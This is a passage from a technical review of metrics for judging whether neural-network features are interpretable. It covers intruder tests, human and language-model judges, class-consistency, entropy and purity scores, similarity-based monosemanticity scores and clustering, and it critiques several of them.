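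The SmolLM2 results may have a similar weakness. Paulo and Belrose matched the number of marks but not their positions, and they note that latents are sometimes active on several adjacent tokens. Random marks would usually be more scattered, which could help a judge find the intruder without reading the text.

Even without such cues, the judge may rely on a simpler property than the researcher had in mind. A rule that compared only which amino acids were marked scored 0.363, slightly better than the judge's 0.343, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the judge also passed with this rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the genuine samples, the judge scored 0.153, no better than guessing. A preference for one amino acid is a real shared property, but passing the test is little evidence that a latent detects, say, the places where a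 protein binds zinc. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that match the genuine samples on the simple property. For a grid of birds against blue skies, the intruder would have a blue sky and no bird.

### Asking people to point and describe

Multiple-choice tasks also let people succeed by elimination. Earlier human studies of vision models showed people some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range. This should have reduced accuracy to chance, or 50%, but people scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably because the weakly activating images still showed what the unit does not respond to.

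Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no options to choose from, and used them to compare six vision models. Two were supervised models, trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large collections of images, with or without captions. They trained an SAE on each model's final representation. For each of 559 ImageNet images, they then selected the three latents that mattered most for classifying it, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model. The results describe the latents that these models use for classification, not a random sample of all latents.

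For each latent, participants saw nine highly activating images, heatmaps of where the latent was active in them, and an image generated to activate it. In the localizability task, they then clicked where they thought the latent would be active in a new image. The score depends on how strong the heatmap is at that point compared with the rest of the image, and chance level is 50. In the semanticity task, participants described the latent in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions on plausibility, which is their CLIP similarity to crops of the top images (chance level is 0.19), and on agreement, which is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

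The researchers recruited about 440 native English speakers online and kept the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and completion time. These participants gave about 13,400 responses. The table shows the median score for each model, along with the participants' confidence:

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
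| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

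None of the three interpretability scores correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet classification, image segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but six models are too few to show this. All the correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and the strongest had a p-value of 0.07. There is therefore no evidence here that more capable models are easier to interpret, and they may be harder. Interpretability correlated strongly with how concentrated a latent's activity was in one part of the image (0.91 for localizability), although a correlation across six models can't show that this is the cause.

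Participants gave DINOv2 the highest confidence ratings, but it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A researcher who feels sure of a grid's meaning after informally inspecting it may be similarly overconfident.

### When a model can stand in for people

Researchers can use model judges to test thousands of latents, but they need evidence that the models judge as people would. In the SmolLM2 study, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Claude also tended to score latents lower than people did, so it probably wasn't finding obscure patterns that people would miss. These results are good evidence for using a strong language model to judge text samples.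 Their main limitation is that the human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what SAE latents tend to look like.

Scores from the four larger language models in the study correlated somewhat more with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human judge's scores (0.77 to 0.84). The models may share blind spots, but the human scores were also noisier because they came from fewer trials, and noise lowers correlations. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27% on the same latents, so a low score can reflect a weak judge as well as a meaningless latent.

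A model that agrees with human judges on text may not agree with them on images or proteins. Jedryszek and Crook had no human judges for their 141 latents and list this among the study's limitations. A reasonable approach is to have people judge a random subset of the samples under the same conditions as the model, and to use the model for the rest only if the two sets of scores match well.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhou and colleagues told their AI raters to identify the most salient shared concept, which presupposes that one exists, although the raters could still reject it by giving a rating of 1. Bağcı and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, asking what concept each grid captures "or why it seems incoherent." In the Boltz-1 study, the researchers told the judge to consider amino-acid identity first, and they think this probably strengthened its reliance on that property.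 People are suggestible too. Annotators of the language model BERT found convincing patterns, but the patterns changed with the dataset.

Judges, whether people or models, should be blind to which method produced the samples, how they have already been described, and how strongly each one activates the latent. People remember earlier trials, so Paulo and Belrose mixed the latents to avoid long runs of the same one. A language model can judge each trial without seeing earlier ones, but it may favour samples in certain positions. The judge in the Boltz-1 study found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first and 40% when it came last. Because the order was random, this bias added noise without favouring any particular latent.

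Finally, a judge should be tested on cases with known answers. Jedryszek and Crook at first limited the judge's replies to 16 tokens, and almost every latent scored near chance. Suspicious of this result, they tested the judge on 20 latents they already knew to respond to a single amino acid, and it scored 0.17. With a limit of 512 tokens, which gave it room to reason before answering, it scored 0.97 on the same latents. On scrambled trials, where all five samples came from different latents, it scored 0.17, as it should when there is no pattern to find.

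## Scoring consistency with class labels

When the images in a dataset have class labels, a program can score every dimension without a judge. The usual score is the share of all the images activating a dimension that belong to the most frequent class among them. Wang and colleagues call this the class consistency rate and used it to compare ordinary contrastive learning with their non-negative version. Cui and colleagues call it semantic consistency and give an explicit formula.

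Write $z_j(x)$ for the value of dimension $j$ on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $S_j$ for the set of images on which the dimension is active, meaning that $|z_j(x)| > 10^{-5}$. The dimension's class consistency rate is

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = \max_{c}\ \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in S_j : y = c\}\big|}{|S_j|}$$

If a dimension is active on 30 dogs, 6 cats and 4 horses, its rate is 30/40, or 75%. A model's score is the average rate over all dimensions that are active on at least one image.

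### How non-negative contrastive learning produces exact zeros

The rate is informative only if dimensions are inactive on many images, and those of ordinary contrastive features almost never are. Non-negative contrastive learning changes this by applying a ReLU to the network's final outputs before computing the loss. The published code for the method, PKU-ML's *non neg* (2024), does this in one extra line.

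The loss then favors many exact zeros, because it pushes down the dot product of two unrelated images. Features that can be negative can reach a low dot product by cancellation, as in $(1, 1)\cdot(1, -1) = 0$, where both images are non-zero on both dimensions. Non-negative features can't cancel, so their dot product is zero only if, on every dimension, at least one of the two images is zero. Each image is therefore inactive on most dimensions, and Wang and colleagues found that around 90% of an image's values were zero.

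A more familiar way to encourage zeros is to penalise the total size of the values. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a variant of the contrastive loss, and only 0.03% of the values became zero, compared with 69.65% for the non-negative method. A penalty makes values small, but without a ReLU at the end they rarely become exactly zero. A value of 0.0001 still counts as active in the class consistency rate.

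Wang and colleagues also worked out what the features should look like in an ideal case. They assume that the images come from hidden categories, called latent classes, and that the two images in a positive pair always come from the same one. If the network has one dimension for each latent class $c_j$, an optimal solution for that variant of the loss is

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{P(c_j \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c_j)}}$$

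Each dimension is then active only on images that have some probability of belonging to its latent class. Latent classes can be finer than the labels, as dog breeds are finer than the label "dog". If every image belongs to a single latent class and every latent class falls within one label, every dimension has a class consistency rate of 100%.

### Scores for three kinds of features

Trained networks fall well short of this ideal. Cui and colleagues attribute part of the gap to features that different classes share, such as the blue sky behind birds and planes. Training pushes the sky dimension down to separate a bird from a plane, but matching two crops of the same bird photograph pushes it back up. Their method, BayesNCL, adds a small network, the gating head, that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of each image. If the number is 0.5 or lower, the method sets that dimension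 to zero for that image. A penalty keeps the gates' rate of openness close to a target of 80% on the CIFAR datasets and 60% on ImageNet-100. Cui and colleagues argue that a dimension active on nearly every image does little to tell images apart, so the benefit of keeping its gate open is smaller than the penalty.

They trained all three kinds of features with the same small encoder, a ResNet-18. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 classes. The average class consistency rates, in percent, were:

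| Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Non-negative | 53.82 | 9.91 | 14.93 |
| BayesNCL | 56.50 | 22.02 | 36.14 |

The scores for the 100-class datasets are lower than earlier descriptions of the method suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Interpretability*, a follow-up by some of the method's developers, that each non-negative dimension is "almost only activated with samples from the same class." In Cui and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model, however, about 90% of the images that activate an average dimension come from outside its most frequent class.

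BayesNCL's advantage also depends on batch size and the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it scores more than twice as high as the non-negative method when both train on batches of 256 images, but with batches of 4,096 it scores 22.25 and the non-negative method 19.99. On ImageNet-100, the non-negative method's score rises from 6.73 with 256 dimensions to 17.58 with 4,096. BayesNCL's score peaks at 2,048 dimensions, the size in the table, and drops to 24.92 at 4,096.

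### Why ordinary features get the lowest possible score

The scores for ordinary features are exactly one divided by the number of classes, and would be the same whatever the features responded to. These features have no final ReLU, so every dimension counts as active on every image, and the active images are the whole test set, which has equal numbers of each class. A dimension with a value of 5 on every dog and 0.01 on everything else would be an excellent dog detector, but it would still score 10% on CIFAR-10.

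Activation frequency limits the scores of sparse features as well. With $C$ equally common classes, a dimension active on a share $a$ of the images can score at most $1/(Ca)$, or 100% if that is lower. Once it is active on every image of its main class, any further images have to come from other classes. On CIFAR-100, the limit is 10% for a dimension active on 10% of the images and 2% for one active on half of them.

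Cui and colleagues measured the rank correlation between activation frequency and class consistency during training on CIFAR-100. In the non-negative model, it was between −0.86 and −0.91 at all ten checkpoints. They cite this as part of the evidence that common features receive conflicting training signals and so fail to specialise. But the upper limit alone would produce a strong negative correlation. BayesNCL is a useful comparison because it mostly weakened the link between activation frequency and unstable training signals (a correlation of −0.07 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 to 0.82 in the non-negative model). Yet the correlation between frequency and consistency stayed between −0.79 and −0.95. It should have weakened too if unstable signals were the main reason that common dimensions score badly.

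Class consistency depends heavily on the threshold for counting a dimension as active. Neither paper tests this, but it follows from the definitions. Adding 0.001 to every output of a trained non-negative model would leave each dimension's ranking of the images unchanged, so every grid of top-activating samples would stay the same. The similarities between images would hardly change either. For unit-length vectors with 25 active dimensions out of 256, each dot product would grow by about 0.01 at most. But every dimension would now be active on every image, so the model's class consistency on CIFAR-10 would fall from 53.82% to 10%. The same change would lower BayesNCL's class consistency on ImageNet-100 from 36.14% to 1%.

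Shuffling a dimension's non-zero values among the images that activate it can completely change its grid of top-activating images. The class consistency rate stays the same because it depends only on which images pass the threshold, not on how they rank. This helps explain why most columns in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 grids stay within one class, even though Cui and colleagues measured an average rate of 9.91% for the same method.

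A comparison between dense and sparse features should therefore count the same share of images as active for both, such as each dimension's top 1%. Otherwise, the method that produces more zeros has an advantage regardless of what its dimensions respond to.

### Entropy: how activity is spread over the classes

The class consistency rate ignores everything except the largest class. A dimension that is active on 50% dogs and 50% wolves gets the same score as one that is active on 50% dogs and a mixture of fifty other classes. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. If $p_{j,c}$ is the share of dimension $j$'s activity that belongs to class $c$, the entropy is

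$$H_j = -\sum_{c} p_{j,c} \ln p_{j,c}$$

The entropy $H$ of a feature's activity across classes is zero if all the activity belongs to one class and $\ln C$ if it is spread evenly over $C$ classes. Taking $e^{H}$ converts the entropy into an equivalent number of equally common classes, which is easier to interpret.

Cui and colleagues calculate the shares in three ways. $H_{\text{freq}}$ counts active images, $H_{\text{sum}}$ adds up their activation values, and $H_{\text{mean}}$ divides each class's total activation by the number of images in that class. The choice can even change which class appears to dominate. Take a dataset of 900 dogs and 100 cats, and a dimension with a value of 1 on 90 of the dogs, 2 on 50 of the cats, and 0 on all other images:

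| Version | Dogs' share | Cats' share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_{\text{freq}}$ | 64% | 36% | 0.65 |
| $H_{\text{sum}}$ | 47% | 53% | 0.69 |
| $H_{\text{mean}}$ | 9% | 91% | 0.30 |

Most of the images that activate the dimension show dogs, but a cat image is five times as likely as a dog image to activate it, and activates it twice as strongly.

In Cui and colleagues' results, the average $H_{\text{freq}}$ of ordinary features was at its maximum on all three datasets, 2.30 ($\ln 10$) on CIFAR-10 and 4.61 ($\ln 100$) on the other two, for the same reason that the class consistency rate was at its minimum. On ImageNet-100, the non-negative features averaged 3.26, equivalent to 26 equally common classes, and the BayesNCL features averaged 2.37, equivalent to 11.

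$H_{\text{sum}}$ is much less sensitive to the threshold, because tiny values contribute little to a total. Suppose a dimension has a value of 0.2 on all 1,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 0 on the other 9,000. Adding 0.001 to every value lowers the dimension's class consistency rate from 100% to 10%, but the main class still accounts for 96% of the total activation. A similar, older measure in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's strongest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, so a neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1.

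Using both kinds of score can show whether a difference between methods is only a threshold effect. Cui and colleagues tested a version of BayesNCL with soft gates, which scale a dimension down instead of switching it off. Its class consistency on CIFAR-100 was 8.54%, compared with 22.02% for hard gates. Part of this drop could be a threshold effect, because a value that a soft gate has reduced by 99% usually still counts as active. But $H_{\text{sum}}$ was also worse, at 3.32 compared with 2.70, so the soft gates did leave strong activations spread over more classes.

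However, $H_{\text{sum}}$ is not very useful for ordinary features. It uses absolute values, so a dimension that is strongly positive on five classes and equally negative on the other five gets the maximum entropy, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

The published $H_{\text{mean}}$ values should be read with some caution. The formulas for $H_{\text{mean}}$ and $H_{\text{sum}}$ give the same result when all classes have the same number of images. The test sets must be balanced, or the ordinary features would not have scored exactly 1%. Yet BayesNCL's two values on CIFAR-100 are 2.70 and 3.20, so the calculation probably differed from the formula.

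### Top-K purity and its chance level

Top-K purity is the fraction of the K top-activating samples that belong to the most frequent class among them. If eight of the top ten images are dogs, the purity is 0.8. Of the label-based scores, it comes closest to what a viewer sees in a grid. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it treats dense and sparse features alike, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change it. For a signed dimension, one can calculate it separately for the most positive and the most negative samples.

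It is easy to assume that a meaningless dimension would have a purity of 0.10 on ten balanced classes. That would be correct if someone had named the class in advance. But the score uses whichever class turns out to be most common, and in a small sample some class nearly always appears more than once. For ten random images from ten balanced classes, the probabilities are:

| Count of the most frequent class | Probability |
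|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 47.7% |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.6% |

The average count is 2.75, so the chance level is about 0.275, and a purity of 0.3 is no evidence of a shared meaning. A purity of 0.5 is fairly unusual for a single dimension, but about eight of 512 meaningless dimensions would reach it by chance.

The chance level depends on both K and the number of classes:

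| K | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

These figures assume independent draws and balanced classes. For other datasets, shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the purity each time gives the chance level.

Purity and class consistency can differ greatly for the same dimension. Suppose a dimension is active on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 300 of them of birds, and no other class is more common. If the ten images with the strongest activations all show birds, the purity is 100% while the class consistency rate is 15%.

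### When the classes don't match the concept

Both scores treat the labels as the only possible meanings. Labels can be too fine for a concept. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees, so a dimension that is active on all trees equally, and on nothing else, has a class consistency rate of 20%. The same dimension scores 100% with the dataset's coarser labels, which put all five trees in one class. Labels can also be too coarse. A dimension that mixes two dog breeds that look unrelated scores 100% if both have the label "dog".

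Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the vision part of CLIP. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of the labels among its top images, weighted by activation, and the standard deviation of the label numbers. Related ImageNet classes tend to have nearby numbers because the labels follow a hierarchy of meanings. High entropy with a small standard deviation thus suggests a family of related classes, while a large standard deviation suggests either a mixture or a concept that has little to do with the classes.

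Concepts that cut across classes are the most serious problem for label-based scores. Lim and colleagues found that interpretable latents with low entropy usually represented something specific, such as a single class, while those with high entropy could represent a style shared by all the images. One latent detected the word "MILK" in images. But many latents with high entropy and rare, weak activations were uninterpretable. So high entropy alone can't distinguish a clear concept that crosses classes from noise.

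Cui and colleagues' examples show the same thing. The non-negative dimensions with the highest entropy had top images that shared backgrounds such as grass or water. Among the dimensions that BayesNCL often switched off, one had top images of cages, window screens and keyboards, which all contain a grid pattern. A person could easily name these dimensions, but they get poor scores because grass and grids appear in many classes. BayesNCL aims to suppress this kind of dimension, so some of its improvement may come from fewer readable background dimensions rather than cleaner object dimensions. Its features still carry background information, since a linear classifier trained on them could tell land from water backgrounds with 93.38% accuracy, about the same as with the non-negative features (93.33%).

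One remedy is to use labels for the concept being tested. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports latents for blond hair, for land and water backgrounds, and for images containing text. Labels for these attributes would test such latents fairly, whereas object classes would make them look inconsistent. But someone has to think of the attribute first, and no label set covers everything a network might represent.

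Class imbalance also distorts the scores. If 60% of a dataset's images show dogs, any dimension that is active on every image has a class consistency rate of 60%. The simplest solution is to use a balanced test set, as in the experiments above. Otherwise, one can compare the share of each class that activates the dimension, which would have shown that the dimension in the earlier example was more likely to activate on cats.

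### Dead and rare dimensions

The class consistency rate of a dead dimension would be zero divided by zero, so Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both leave such dimensions out. This is sensible, but it means a model's average can rise when its worst dimensions die. On ImageNet-100, only 48% of the non-negative model's dimensions and 50% of BayesNCL's were active on any image. These shares are too similar to explain BayesNCL's higher score there.

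Dead dimensions matter more in other comparisons. A version of BayesNCL with a simpler gating head scored 40.85% on ImageNet-100, against 36.14% for the standard version, but only 35% of its dimensions were active. Counting dead dimensions as zero would reverse the order, with 14.3% for the simpler version and 18.1% for the standard one. On CIFAR-10, it would put the non-negative model ahead of BayesNCL, 51.1% to 50.3%. Counting them as zero is harsh, though, because an unused dimension doesn't mislead anyone.

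Rare dimensions are harder to deal with, because they stay in the average and tend to raise it. A dimension active on a single image always scores 100%. One active on five random CIFAR-100 images has an expected score of 22%, which is the chance level for top-5 purity and also happens to equal BayesNCL's average on that dataset. BayesNCL's dimensions can't all be that rare, since their average $H_{\text{freq}}$ of 3.09 corresponds to about 22 classes and five images can cover at most five. But Wang and colleagues noticed that many non-negative dimensions are active on only a few examples, and each counts as much in the average as a dimension active on hundreds. Setting a minimum number of active images, or subtracting the chance level for the number of images each dimension is active on, would reduce the problem.

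Another option is to reward dimensions for covering their class. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) scores SAE latents on ten ImageNet classes with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of active images that belong to the class) with recall $R$ (the share of the class that activates the latent):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For a latent's most frequent class, precision equals the class consistency rate. A latent active on only one image, from a class of 1,000, has perfect precision but an $F_1$ of 0.002. The best latents of one type of SAE reached an $F_1$ of 1 for a few classes, including the French horn and the gas pump. However, $F_1$ also penalises useful detail. A latent that responds to every image of one dog breed, and to nothing else, scores only 0.18 if that breed makes up a tenth of the class "dog".

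## Scoring consistency without labels

A program can score a dimension without class labels if it can measure how alike two samples are. The usual way is to run both images through a pretrained network, called the encoder, and compare the resulting vectors $e_n$ and $e_m$ by their cosine similarity:

$$s_{nm} = \frac{e_n \cdot e_m}{\lVert e_n\rVert\,\lVert e_m\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two image vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A dimension scores well if the images that activate it have similar vectors. It can therefore score well even if it represents a concept that nobody has labelled, such as grass or a grid pattern, as long as the encoder gives images of that concept similar vectors.

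### The average similarity of the top images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index, which is the average similarity over all pairs of the $M$ top-activating images:

$$\mathrm{II} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

They use $M = 5$, which gives ten pairs. (Their published formula also counts each image's similarity to itself and divides by $M$ alone, but for a fixed $M$ this doesn't change how dimensions rank.)

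They tried three measures of similarity. One compares the average colours of the two images. Another, LPIPS, compares their activations in several layers of an image classifier. The third, label similarity, is 1 if the images have the same class and 0 otherwise. With this measure, the index is closely related to top-K purity. If ten images show eight dogs and two cats, the purity is 0.8 and the index is 29/45, or 0.64.

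To check LPIPS against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues reused data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a study of 84 randomly selected units in each of nine models, with 30 participants per unit. Participants chose which of two new images would strongly activate a unit. Klindt and colleagues had a program choose the image most similar, by LPIPS, to any of the unit's nine top images, and compared its choices with the participants'. In the early layers of a ResNet-50 classifier, the agreement reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, so they limited most of their further analysis to an early layer. The result shows that LPIPS can predict people's choices to some extent, but it doesn't show whether people find units with a high index easier to interpret.

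### Weighting every image by its activation

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a MonoSemanticity score that uses every image in the dataset, not a fixed number of top images, and gives more weight to those with stronger activations. The first step is to rescale the dimension's values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

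$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

The score is then the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled values:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Take a dimension with a value of 10 on a beagle, 8 on a terrier, 5 on a car and 0 on a plane. The rescaled values are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. With made-up similarities, the calculation is:

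| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, terrier | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Beagle, car | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Terrier, car | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Three pairs with the plane | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.86 |

The score is 0.86/1.70, or 0.51. Without weights, the average over the three images that activate the dimension would be 0.40, so the weighting gives the dogs more influence than the car.

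The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give 0.86/6, or 0.14. A dimension could score close to 1 only if nearly every image in the dataset activated it fully. Since the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, the researchers almost certainly divided by the total weight.

They tested the score on 1,000 pairs of neurons and SAE latents. For each pair, three people recruited online saw two grids of 16 top-activating images and chose the one that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing." The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, up to 100% for the largest gaps.)

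This is much better evidence than exists for the interpretability index, but it has two limitations. The researchers deliberately included similar numbers of pairs with small and large score gaps, but two SAE latents picked at random would usually differ by less than 0.3, where agreement was only about 56% to 71%. The researchers also asked people which images looked more similar, which is what the score measures, so the study can't show whether similar-looking images share a single meaning.

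The rescaling is a problem for dimensions that can be negative. Suppose the example has a fifth image with a value of −10. The other four rescaled values become 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, so the plane now counts toward the score. If its similarity is 0.1 to each dog and 0.3 to the car, the score drops from 0.51 to 0.34, even though the top images are the same.

In a dataset of 50,000 images, this effect can dominate the score. A raw neuron typically has middling values on most images, so ordinary images get nearly all the weight and the score approaches the average similarity of two random images. This probably explains why the raw neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 across 768 neurons. Those scores are implausibly uniform if they reflect what each neuron responds to. The latents of one SAE trained on the same layer averaged 0.19, but the gap is weak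 evidence that the raw neurons' top images are less consistent. Class consistency rates can't fairly compare ordinary contrastive features with sparse ones for much the same reason.

Rare latents can get misleadingly high scores. For example, a latent active on only two photographs of the same koala would score close to 1. In the widest SAEs, which had 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, the best latent scored 1.00 at every layer tested. But the average score across latents in the last layer was 0.13, lower than for an SAE one sixteenth as wide. Reporting only the best latents can therefore make wider SAEs look better than they are.

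### Comparing sets of active latents

Scores also depend on how the encoder arranges its vectors. In some encoders, all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP giving the highest scores whichever model the SAE came from.

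The study proposes a Tversky score that needs no separate encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if its value is above its average on the training data. For two images with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity between two images is the Jaccard index of the latents they activate, a special case of a similarity measure by the psychologist Amos Tversky. If one bird photograph activates latents for beaks, feathers, wings and sky, and another activates latents for beaks, feathers, wings and grass, they share three of the five latents activated in total, so their similarity is 0.6. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

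The rank correlation between the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores of individual latents was mostly above 0.75 for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. One DINOv3 latent, whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food, had a Tversky score of 0.05, lower than the scores of most other latents shown, but a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3. This example favours the Tversky score, but the study had no human judges, so we can't tell from it which score is better in general.

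The researchers ran a deletion test. They trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents that mattered most for a class, and measured how much the accuracy for that class dropped. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the drop after removing four latents correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the average MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 for Tversky and 0.89 for MonoSemanticity. However, the SAEs also differed in how many latents they allowed to be active at once, which could affect both the scores and the drop in accuracy.

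Sparsity affects the Tversky score directly, because any two images in the calculation share at least the latent being scored. If every image has ten active latents, the lowest possible similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents, it is 1/127, or 0.008. This may partly explain why the sparsest SAEs of one type scored highest.

Latents also score higher when their images have other things in common. A latent for bird wings scores well because wings usually come with beaks and feathers. A latent for the colour red might be active on cars, apples and stop signs, which activate few other latents in common, so it would get a low score despite having one clear meaning.

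### What an average hides

Suppose the top ten images of a dimension form two tight groups, five cats and five cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a group and 25 are between groups, so the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 25 \times 0.2}{45} = 0.51$$

Ten loosely related images, such as various outdoor scenes, also average 0.51 if every pair has a similarity of 0.51. The interpretability index therefore gives the same score to the first dimension, which has two clear meanings, and the second, which has one vague meaning or none. A small second group can also be easy to miss, because eight cats and two cars average 0.65.

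A histogram of the pairwise similarities separates the two cases, since the mixture has one peak at 0.9 and another at 0.2. The silhouette coefficient does so with a single number. For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other images in its group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The coefficient is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If distance is one minus similarity, each image in the mixture has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, which gives 0.875. No matter how we divide the images in the loose set, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.49, which gives 0.

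### Clustering the top samples

The calculation above takes the groups as given, but a clustering algorithm has to find them. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, using the 100 top-activating images of individual neurons in the classifier Inception V3. They measured the distance between the images' activation vectors in the neuron's own layer, merged nearby images into clusters until the remaining clusters were too far apart, and then removed outliers and clusters of fewer than five images. One neuron's images split into apples and sports scenes, while another cluster, of three images with a net-like pattern, was too small to keep.

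The number of clusters depends on the maximum distance at which two clusters are merged. For a neuron active on underwater images, a lower threshold separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes, while a higher one produced a single cluster. Both groupings are valid, so a count of a neuron's meanings is informative only alongside the threshold used. Eight people took a small intruder test on images from the resulting clusters and made no mistakes. This supports the claim that each cluster has a theme, but it doesn't support any particular number of clusters.

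Clustering algorithms also find groups in data that has none. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to correct for this by comparing each result with a null distribution, meaning the scores to expect by chance. For each channel of a ResNet-50, they:

1. Collect the 50 image patches that activate the channel most and turn them into vectors with CLIP.
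2. Divide the vectors into two, three, four or five clusters, and keep the division with the highest average silhouette coefficient, $S$.
3. Measure how closely the clusters match the images' class labels, $Q$.
4. Compare each cluster's average vector with a list of text descriptions, and take the gap in similarity between the best and second-best match. The average gap is $D$.
5. Express each of the three scores as a number of standard deviations above its average in 20 null samples, convert this to a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the three values.

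A channel exactly at chance scores 0.5 on each part and 0.125 overall. A high index means the channel appears polysemantic, with clusters that are separate, match the classes and are easy to name. Because $Q$ uses class labels, the index is only partly label-free.

The researchers create null samples for $Q$ by shuffling the cluster assignments, which is sound. For $D$, they shuffle the text vectors or use descriptions from an unrelated domain. For $S$, they rotate all the patch vectors at random. This can't work as described, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so the rotated patches have the same clusters as the originals. A better null distribution would come from random points in a single cloud with the same average and spread as the real vectors.

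Gupta and Kumar report that the full index separates real channels from null samples with an AUC of 0.987 in the network's last stage and 0.940 in the stage before it. $S$ alone has an AUC of 1.000 in the last stage. If the null samples were rotations, as described, that AUC should have been close to 0.5, so the calculation must have differed from the description. This makes the results for the full index hard to interpret.

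The index was also unstable. When the researchers used 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking of channels correlated at only about 0.42 with the original. Replacing the text encoder gave $D$ scores that correlated at 0.21 with the originals. $D$ also measures whether each cluster has a clear name but not whether the names differ, so two clusters of dogs could both score well.

They interpret higher scores in the last stage as evidence that polysemanticity increases with depth. But the earlier stage contains more detectors of textures such as fur and stripes, which appear in many classes. A channel that mixes two textures would get a low $Q$ despite being polysemantic, so the difference between stages may partly reflect how the index defines a meaning.

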